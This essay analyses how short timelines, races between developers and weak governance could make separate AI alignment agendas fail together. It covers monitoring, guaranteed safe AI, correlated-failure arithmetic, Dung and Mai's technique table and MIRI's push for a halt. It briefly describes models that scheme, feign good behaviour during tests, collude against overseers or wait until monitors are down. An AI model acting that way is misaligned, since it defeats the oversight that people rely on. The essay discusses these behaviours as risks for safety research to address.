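# Short timelines and competition as shared causes of failure for AI alignment research

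## Two kinds of alignment research and the deadline they share

AI alignment is research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, or at least not cause a catastrophe. Researchers disagree about how to achieve this and pursue many programmes, called alignment agendas, each based on its own account of what would make a powerful system safe. Some agendas consist mostly of experiments on existing models, while others aim at mathematical proof.

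Spreading research across several agendas makes sense as insurance, because nobody knows which account is right and one agenda may succeed where another fails. This insurance protects much less if the agendas share a common cause of failure, meaning one condition that makes several of them more likely to fail at the same time. The possible common causes here are too little time, competition among developers and states, and governments unable to hold either back. Whether these threaten every agenda alike depends a good deal on how much work researchers must finish before an agenda is useful.

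### What researchers must finish

Researchers on an empirical agenda train, test, monitor or inspect existing models, and improve their methods by trial and error. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, monitors its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) on a large scale. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026). Anthropic screened each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or over 20,000 actions. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions slipped through. But a screen like this gives some protection as soon as engineers attach it to a model, and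 they can improve it the following month without needing a theory of why models misbehave.

Testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) stresses this point, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. Relying on any test also means assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an accident probably has a low failure rate, unless human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A model that can recognise a test poses a worse problem, since it might behave well only during tests.

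Provable safety is the alternative that they favour: research that aims at a mathematical guarantee, relative to a stated model and specification, that a system stays within safe bounds. Their own design for it is guaranteed safe AI. By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, and three components produce that guarantee:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world
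- a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and issues a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

Under the definition, the specification should also encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible.

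Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls a power grid by deciding every ten seconds how much power each plant and battery should supply. Let *x* be the state of the grid (its frequency, the load on each line, the charge in each battery), *u* the controller's command and *d* whatever the controller does not choose, such as demand, wind or a failed line. The world model is a rule, *x′* = *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*), that gives the next state, together with a list *D* of all the disturbances that engineers consider possible. The specification might require that the frequency stay within a narrow band and that no line carry more than its rated load.

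The verifier then looks for a set of states *S* that contains the starting state and lies inside the permitted limits. It must also show that from any state in *S*, the controller's command leads to a state in *S*, whatever disturbance in *D* occurs. If it finds such a set, the modelled grid can never break the specification. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach does not depend on how developers built the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it.

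All of this holds for the model, and the real grid may differ. They give a formula for the gap. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every ten seconds takes about 3.15 million steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe year is only about 4%. Raising it above 99% requires an ε of around one in a billion. The 4% is a lower bound, and the grid might do far better, but the calculation shows how heavily the guarantee depends on the world model's accuracy.

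Engineers can reasonably be asked to do this for a power grid, because the physics is well understood and writing safety specifications is already routine in the design of automatic controllers. The task quickly gets harder when a system deals with people. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, someone has to define harm, which has disputed edges, and then model enough of the world to predict where a piece of advice will lead. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of human users or the world economy entirely by hand, and they look to machine learning to supply much of it. They also rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read and check), with ad hoc testing at level 1, and hold that only the top three levels give strong assurance. They wrote in 2024 that reaching the upper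 levels took highly specialised labour even for fairly simple properties of software, though they expected AI to take over much of that labour.

So an empirical method can be useful when half finished, but a guarantee for a general-purpose AI usually can't. A monitor that catches some dangerous actions is better than no monitor. A world model and a specification guarantee nothing without a verifier, and even a flawless proof doesn't protect against a danger that its world model omits. Some more modest guarantees are exceptions. Dalrymple and colleagues list products that wouldn't need an elaborate world model, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places. Formal researchers could deliver some of these long before anyone verifies a general-purpose assistant, and the British research agency ARIA funds work towards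 guarantees of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme.

### Time, rivals and the price of safety

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and the most important level here is the ability to automate AI research. Short timelines put this within a few years, while long timelines put it a decade or more away. This ability matters because once AI systems can build better ones, progress may no longer be limited by the speed of human researchers. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this could happen before most institutions are prepared for it.

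The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that usually comes with making a system safe. Anthropic's screen, for instance, uses computing power and delays each action while it runs. Soni reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. (This figure is on the low side because the company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability.) That share is not the safety tax itself, which nobody seems to have measured across agendas. It seems clear, though, that the tax falls at different times. Developers who rely on empirical methods bear it model by model. Guaranteed safe AI puts most of it at the beginning, as years of modelling before the first guarantee, although its proponents hope that the finished systems would compete with unverified ones.

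How large a tax a developer can bear depends on its rivals. Race dynamics are the pressure on developers or states to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because rivals may get ahead. Lead time is the months or years that a developer or coalition can spend on safety before a rival catches up. A developer with a year's lead can accept a six-month delay, but the same delay may be ruinous if its lead is only two months. Anthropic's position on pausing shows this pressure affecting a company that openly worries about it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would slow or pause its development if its rivals verifiably did the same, which implies that it thinks a pause could be worthwhile but will not commit to one alone.

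Governments could in principle relieve that pressure. But governance is weak unless an outside body can find out what developers are doing, judge whether it is safe and make them stop if it isn't. Finding out what they are doing is already hard. Anthropic has called for the smallest possible gap between what leading labs know and what the public knows (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But this access is voluntary, and Anthropic can decide how much to give.

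METR, an outside research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's reviewers disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition weakened governance in this case, which suggests that these conditions are not independent. Proposed remedies include draft laws and the shared limits on development that Kaplan weighs up in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

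### Where the deadline stands at the end of 2026

One way to estimate the deadline is to ask people who work on the problem. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed expected attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system, or collection of systems, able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it.

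Respondents gave the year by which they saw "a 50% chance we will have developed AGI". The median answer was 2033, with half of the answers between 2031 and 2036 and all of them between 2027 and 2045. About 22% of respondents gave at least even odds of AGI by 2030, and 73% by 2035. The 48 respondents who also gave a year for a 25% chance had a median answer of 2030.

These dates are probably too late for AI that can do AI research, because the definition also includes physical jobs such as barber and builder. Several respondents said that physical work had pushed their answers back, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, which include AI research. If most of the others would make a similar adjustment, the survey suggests that systems could do AI research around 2030 to 2032.

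The question on risk was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and respondents differed on what counted as disempowerment. Some would not count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped events. Respondents could also pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% picked technical AI safety research. Advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States all ranked higher. Attendees may have seen institutions as the tighter constraint, or they may just have thought technical work already had its share of resources.

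None of this represents the view of AI experts in general. People who think AGI is distant or harmless have little reason to build a career on existential risk, and less to attend a summit about it. One critic complained that the invitations leaned towards a single intellectual circle, and that widely read memos had already promoted some of the priorities the survey found. A much larger 2023 survey, of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues, produced far later dates, with the middle half of its answers for full automation running from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. But it used a stricter standard, and the field has moved very fast in the three years since. Individual forecasts are wide too, and someone who expects a short timeline can still leave real room for a long one. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting AI to advance quickly, gave a 10% chance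 of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

Evidence from inside the companies is more direct. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. (Soni gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes little difference.) The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that ranks leading a step above collaborating. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but ran none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but such a steep rise within half a year is harder to explain by the method.

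AI can do a larger share of the work without speeding up progress, so METR examined whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Messier real-world work may not have sped up as much. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI research was not fully automated by the end of 2026, but its automation was well under way, and a research plan that needs ten undisturbed years seems to rely on that trend not continuing.

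Anyone deciding which agendas to support faces two questions. The first is whether haste and competition would make empirical and formal work fail together, or whether one could succeed under conditions that make the other fail. The second is whether formal work, if it needs a long timeline to succeed, would help mainly in futures where the risk was already lower. The summit survey offers only weak evidence on the second question. Respondents with shorter timelines tended to report higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

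## How one cause can make separate research programmes fail together

Engineers who work with dangerous machinery usually use several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. This is called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how well this approach works for AI. They begin with ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each safeguard fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single safeguard.

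The same arithmetic applies to research agendas if a single agenda that works, and that developers use, is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Nobody has measured how closely the outcomes of real agendas are linked, but an example with invented numbers shows how a shared condition can link them.

Suppose there are five agendas. In calm conditions each fails with probability 0.5, in a rush each fails with probability 0.95, and calm and rush are equally likely. Within each condition the failures are independent, so no agenda drags another down. The overall failure rate of each is the average of 0.5 and 0.95, which is 0.725. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed independence would put the chance that all five fail at 0.725⁵, or about 0.20. The correct calculation takes the two conditions separately:

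0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.016 + 0.387 ≈ 0.40

So the true risk that all five teams fail is twice as high as it seemed, even though they might share no ideas, staff or methods. About 96% of that risk comes from the rush. Having five agendas gives good protection in calm conditions, when they all fail only about 3% of the time, but in a rush they all fail 77% of the time.

This affects which work is worth funding. Doubling the number of agendas to ten, all with the same weakness, lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.40 to 0.30. An estimate that assumed the ten fail independently would be 0.04. Keeping the original five agendas and halving the chance of a rush lowers the chance of total failure to 0.22.

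The result depends heavily on how much the rush raises each agenda's failure rate. If the rate rose only from 0.7 to 0.75, the average would still be 0.725 and the chance of total failure would be 0.203 instead of 0.200, so the correlation would hardly matter. To show that it matters, one has to show that haste greatly worsens the agendas' prospects, not just that it is bad for all of them.

### Programs that failed together

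The problem is familiar in other fields. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives a formula for two protective barriers at a facility such as the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that each barrier fails for reasons of its own, and let *c* be the probability that a common cause, such as a lost power supply, defeats both. Then both fail with a probability of roughly

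*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

If two barriers each fail once in 100 times and their failures have no common cause, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises this to about 11 in 10,000. That cause accounts for about nine tenths of the joint risk, even though it is ten times rarer than either barrier's own failures. Sakharov warns that a second barrier isn't independent just because it exists, and that using different technologies or power sources reduces the danger only in suitable cases.

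Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. To test whether failures were independent, Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran them on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. For groups of three versions, the average failure rate was 0.00004, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been around 0.0000015. Voting therefore made the software about 17 times more reliable than a single version, whereas independent failures would have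 made it over 400 times more reliable.

Critics blamed the joint failures on the students and their working methods. But a group led by NASA tested 20 other programs, written using a method close to the one the critics preferred, and also had to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Many of the faults behind the joint failures seemed unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs, but the same inputs happened to trigger them.

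Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's theory, as Bishop (1995) explains it in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, is that if programmers are more likely to make mistakes on some inputs than on others, even programs written in isolation will tend to fail on the same ones. The five-agenda example works the same way, with the rush in place of difficult inputs. A later refinement of the theory is more hopeful. Different development methods might make different inputs difficult, and joint failures could then be rarer than if the programs failed independently. Bishop describes two faulty functions, one in a nuclear reactor protection program and one in its twin. One could only err by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so they were never wrong at the same time. The equivalent for alignment would be a set of agendas that do badly in different futures.

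### How haste does its damage

The five-agenda example represented haste only as a number. In practice, haste can make an agenda fail because researchers run out of time, developers don't adopt the finished research, or nobody properly checks what developers have adopted. These problems are worth distinguishing because an agenda that is safe from one may be badly exposed to another.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long worked on the theory of alignment, doubts that adding researchers can make up for a short deadline. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that has to be done in sequence. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that people can work on side by side, so 180 researchers could finish them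 in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Researchers have just enough time if AGI is 26 years away, but if it is 24 years away they fail, even if they have completed all the parallel work.

Soares classes observing the behaviour of existing systems as mostly parallel work, since many people could do it at once. He classes work that needs a theory of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, as mostly sequential. Soares argues that technical fields often advance by building on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained on them, finds better ones. If alignment needs several rounds of this, a five-year crash programme will fail no matter how many brilliant people join it. On this view, a short deadline hurts conceptual agendas much more than observational ones.

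The implications for provable safety are less clear. Soares is mainly thinking of basic confusion about how minds work, whereas much of the modelling for guaranteed safe AI could probably be divided among teams, with each modelling a different part of a power grid, for instance. Some of the work is still sequential, because a verifier can't prove anything about the whole grid until somebody has a model and a specification of it.

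The size of the effect is also uncertain. Toby Ord made a similar point in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, calling it "serial depth" and comparing research to a skyscraper whose builders must finish one storey before they start the next. But Ord felt less sure about this than about any other consideration in the essay, and the examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. The 25 years in Soares's model are an illustration, and if the true figure for some agenda is three years, a deadline in the early 2030s might leave enough time.

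A shortage of time hurts practical work as well as theory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investing in evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research, but warns that many of its proposed preparations may not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines, in which human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029. Researchers can improve a monitor month by month, but agreeing on a standard for monitors, and getting companies and governments to follow it, may take years.

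A method can be ready in time and still protect nobody if developers don't adopt it. A commenter on Soares's note asked why other companies and countries would all apply an alignment method just because somebody had found one. Another replied that people would have a reason to use aligned AI if it cost no more to build than unaligned AI and had some benefit. Both have a point, and which one applies depends largely on the safety tax, the extra cost of making AI aligned. A developer in a race may refuse an expensive method, but it may adopt a cheap one sooner than it otherwise would if the method also improves the product. Estimating how strong this pressure is in practice requires formal models of races and evidence about how developers behave.

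Dung and Mai note that even provably safe systems might perform too poorly to compete, in which case nobody would use them. If developers don't adopt safe methods, this also undermines the assumption that one successful method is enough. When several developers can each build a dangerous system, one that accepts the drawbacks of a safe method doesn't make the others' systems safe.

Developers in a hurry may adopt a method on evidence that nobody has examined carefully. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) studies a plan in which AI agents do much of the alignment research and help to judge whether the next generation of AI is safe. It gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong,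 all ten papers are misleading, even though each may be sound given its stated uncertainty.

For illustration, suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper alone would double those odds. Ten independent papers would raise them to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1%. If the ten papers amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is one in three. A reviewer who missed the connection would approve the model believing the risk was about 0.1%.

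Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trace such links to three sources. The AI agents may share weights, training data and the biases of whatever rewarded them in training. Human reviewers share blind spots, and research projects reuse each other's assumptions and methods. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others aren't. A link can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that relied on this being impossible fails at once.

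Haste makes all this worse, because AI agents can produce research faster than people can read it, and reviewers under pressure will miss more. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this danger but don't measure how often it occurs, so its size is hard to compare with that of the other two. But it can connect agendas that seem separate if the same tired reviewers or the same AI model checks all of them. Formal work is partly protected, since a computer can check a proof just as strictly when researchers are in a hurry. But the computer can't determine whether the specification captures what people care about or whether the world model is accurate, and those judgements take time.

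### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai went beyond the arithmetic and tried to work out which real techniques would fail together. By a failure mode they mean circumstances in which a technique has a more than negligible chance of not keeping people safe. They chose seven techniques, mostly ways of training or designing an AI system to be safe in the first place:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer
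- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another AI model supplies some or all of the ratings, following written principles
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns what the supervisor meant and not its mistakes
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner
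- representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with stated uncertainty, but has no goals to pursue in the world
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

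The two failure modes that matter most here are that developers are unwilling or unable to bear a safety tax, and that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. A third is early deception, in which a model learns to feign good behaviour before developers have trained it to be safe. A fourth is that AI systems collude against the people overseeing them. A fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. The last two are that judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it, and that good behaviour learned in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

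Dung and Mai judged each of the 49 combinations by argument, drawing on published experiments where they existed. For the safety tax, they reasoned that companies already use RLHF because it makes models more helpful and less embarrassing, so they will keep paying for it. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers have a strong reason to choose something else. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to break down every task.

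Dung and Mai argue that capability growth defeats RLHF because people can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own ability. For RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, they worry that a sudden jump in capabilities might leave the current generation of AI too weak to supervise the next. Debate is meant to work for superhuman systems, but they suspect that a human judge would eventually be unable to follow the arguments, much as a gorilla couldn't judge a debate between people. Their verdicts are below, where "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

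| Technique | Safety tax unpaid | Extreme or sudden capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
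| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are all cheap and fit into the way companies already train models, but they have almost the same failure modes, so combining them adds much less protection than their number suggests. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering have only that weakness in common, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

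The first two columns are the most relevant to haste. Scientist AI and iterated amplification fail if developers don't accept the safety tax, but the methods with a low safety tax do not. Capability growth causes most of those low-tax methods to fail, along with debate. No technique has a definite "yes" in both columns, so the two pressures affect different agendas.

A race could easily bring both pressures at once, with developers refusing to make sacrifices for safety precisely because they are advancing capabilities as fast as they can. This would undercut the apparent benefit of diversifying across techniques, since the two columns together cover six of the seven. The exception, representation engineering, is still vulnerable to early deception. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs through different faults, and these techniques could likewise fail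 in the same race for different reasons.

### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the cells in their table are their own judgements. A "yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure, which might be 5% or 95%. The example with five agendas showed that the amount of correlation depends on how large the effects are, and the table can't supply those numbers.

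The table and the text also disagree in places. The table clears iterated amplification of both early deception and collusion, while the text says that it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI the table marks capability growth as unclear, but the text concludes that it is a failure mode, since a sufficiently capable system might develop goals of its own or do great harm without any. If the text is right, both pressures strike Scientist AI, and the neat division between them rests on iterated amplification alone. (The discussion also says that early deception is the only weakness of representation engineering, though the table and the earlier text both add dangerous generalisation.)

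The column on capability growth also mixes how far AI advances with how suddenly. Dung and Mai say that speed makes no particular difference to RLHF, which breaks down once AI is far enough beyond human ability, whether that takes three years or thirty. Suddenness itself is the problem only for some techniques, such as weak-to-strong training. No column covers running out of research time or checking things carelessly. The study is therefore better evidence about adoption than about the other damage haste can do.

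The seven techniques Dung and Mai studied do not include formal verification. Their only example of safety by design is Scientist AI, which tries to remove an AI system's goals instead of proving that the system stays within bounds. Guaranteed safe AI would probably share Scientist AI's high safety tax, at least at first, but this is an inference from how much work the modelling would take. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which are among the quickest methods to deploy. They suggested that these could add useful variety because they differ so much from the seven.

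A reader of an article on the study in the online magazine Foom raised a more basic objection. Dung and Mai borrow their approach from fields such as nuclear engineering, where failures are accidents, but an intelligent adversary could make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. This seems right about safeguards stacked around a single scheming model, which could wait until the monitor is down and the human reviewer is asleep. It matters less for research programmes, since a future AI can't make today's researchers miss their deadlines. But it does mean that even a finished set of methods whose failures are weakly correlated could protect less than the arithmetic suggests.

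### Spreading bets over assumptions and deadlines

The idea of spreading research over several agendas is older than the worry about correlation. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work from different assumptions so that at least some of those assumptions would turn out to be right. These were technical assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble current systems, how abstractly to approach a problem, whether to define a safety concept explicitly or let a system learn it from data, and whether to build AI as one unified agent or out of separate parts. On this view, a research programme can be useful because it covers assumptions that no other programme does, and Krakovna thought MIRI's work, though controversial, was useful for this reason.

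A portfolio like the one Krakovna proposes protects against being wrong about the technology, but it does not by itself protect against running out of time, because agendas with very different assumptions may all need fifteen years. It helps indirectly, because people who expect future AI to resemble today's tend to favour experiments and those who don't tend to favour theory. Covering both views will therefore probably produce a mix of faster and slower work, even though the proposal does not select agendas for speed.

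In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Ord argues that anyone this uncertain should hedge across arrival dates, preparing for an early one without abandoning slow projects. A book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, because Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also starts from the premise that short and long timelines call for different strategies.

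Suppose that, in the five-agenda example, haste made no difference to two of the agendas, which failed with probability 0.725 whatever the conditions. Every agenda would have the same overall failure rate as before, but the chance that all five fail would drop from 0.40 to 0.26. To get that benefit, funders need agendas that can withstand competitive pressure as well as short deadlines. A quick method with a high safety tax might be ready in time and still go unused, so a portfolio built to survive haste has to include methods that vary in safety tax as well as in speed.

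## The view that no agenda will be ready unless development is halted

Pursuing several agendas helps only if at least one of them can succeed in time. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, think all current agendas, formal and empirical alike, will fall short unless governments first stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, possibly for decades. They reached this conclusion after years of trying to solve alignment themselves.

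### From mathematics to policy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. Unlike a chess program, which stands outside the small world it deals with, a powerful AI would be part of the world it reasons about and would have to reason about itself. MIRI's researchers wanted a formal description of such a system.

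MIRI's research aimed to clear up basic confusions so that later developers could understand the problem. MIRI didn't expect this work to produce a recipe for safe AI or a guarantee about any particular system. Its *2018 Update* (2018) compares the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone understands Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, staff had come to think AGI before 2035 somewhat more likely, which changed their view of which research could produce results in time. That year they began a more practical line of work, in which engineers built software to test ideas about intelligence. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside today's AI models step by step until they perform well. Staff wanted the alternative to be as widely applicable but to produce systems people could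 understand and direct. They also believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up this work, whereas only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up agent foundations. In the terms of Soares's later note, they were trying to make sequential research more parallel because they thought speed was essential.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. But MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) cites slowness as one reason for stopping, since the field was "working under a deadline". So a deadline helped end at least one alignment agenda. It is much less clear whether the agenda would have succeeded with more time, and outsiders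 can't easily judge because MIRI kept most of the work private.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". MIRI officially changed its strategy in January 2024, when Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, put policy and public communication ahead of research. In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon explained that the leadership had grown more doubtful that alignment research would succeed in time unless policy gave it longer. GPT-4 had also impressed some of them more than expected, and the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than expected. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but rated every other known plan lower.

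This pessimism did not depend on AGI being two or three years away. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, or around 2032. That is close to the median of 2033 in the 2026 summit survey, though the definitions of AGI differed.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the update. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help promote regulation in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength over the longer run and wanted more empirical staff. Thiergart considered technical work on safety standards, and on how regulators could measure risk, more likely to have an effect than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. This doubt about quick regulation has held up fairly well, since MIRI's policy researchers wrote in November 2025 that the political will for a halt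 did not yet exist. But Thiergart was mostly disputing how MIRI should spend its effort, and didn't argue that alignment researchers would finish in time.

MIRI's agent foundations team left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) reported that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". A commenter on the newsletter announcing this asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would drop the kind of research that a pause is for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that MIRI was open to other projects that would be valuable if a pause happened. Bensinger personally thought it good that the research existed. The reply implies that the leadership's doubts were not only about time, because the prospect of a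 long pause should then have made agent foundations more attractive.

### Four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. Later that year four of their colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent this: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The argument for a halt has four premises:

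- People understand far too little about how to align AI that is smarter than they are.
- They can't rely on trial and error to fill the gap, because they might not survive the first serious failure.
- AI capabilities are advancing faster than this understanding, so superintelligence will probably come first.
- No developer or country can stop the advance by stopping alone.

If all four are true, a halt has to be worldwide, and it has to begin before alignment research is finished.

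Scher and colleagues cite the way developers make AI models as evidence of how little people understand them. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more. Nobody can tell with certainty from these numbers why a model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. This is good evidence that alignment is unfinished, but weaker evidence of how much work remains. Scher and colleagues describe their argument as general intuitions about difficulty, not a full defence.

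The premise about trial and error rules out most empirical agendas. Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, a coup eventually becomes possible, and the general's behaviour before then may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. The problem is worse with AI because the system itself also changes as it grows more powerful. Bensinger calls today's safety research insufficient but not irrelevant.

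Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next closest competitor did. Anthropic is willing to slow down only if its rivals verifiably do the same, which fits the premise that competition limits what a developer can gain by pausing alone.

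Only the claim that capabilities are advancing faster than understanding is directly about time. Poor understanding and the lack of second chances make alignment hard at any pace of development, while competition explains why nobody can gain extra years by acting alone.

### When extra years are not enough

Bensinger agrees that slower progress would help, but only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold. If that comparison is right, the difficulty of alignment is itself a shared cause of failure, and a halt would not remove it.

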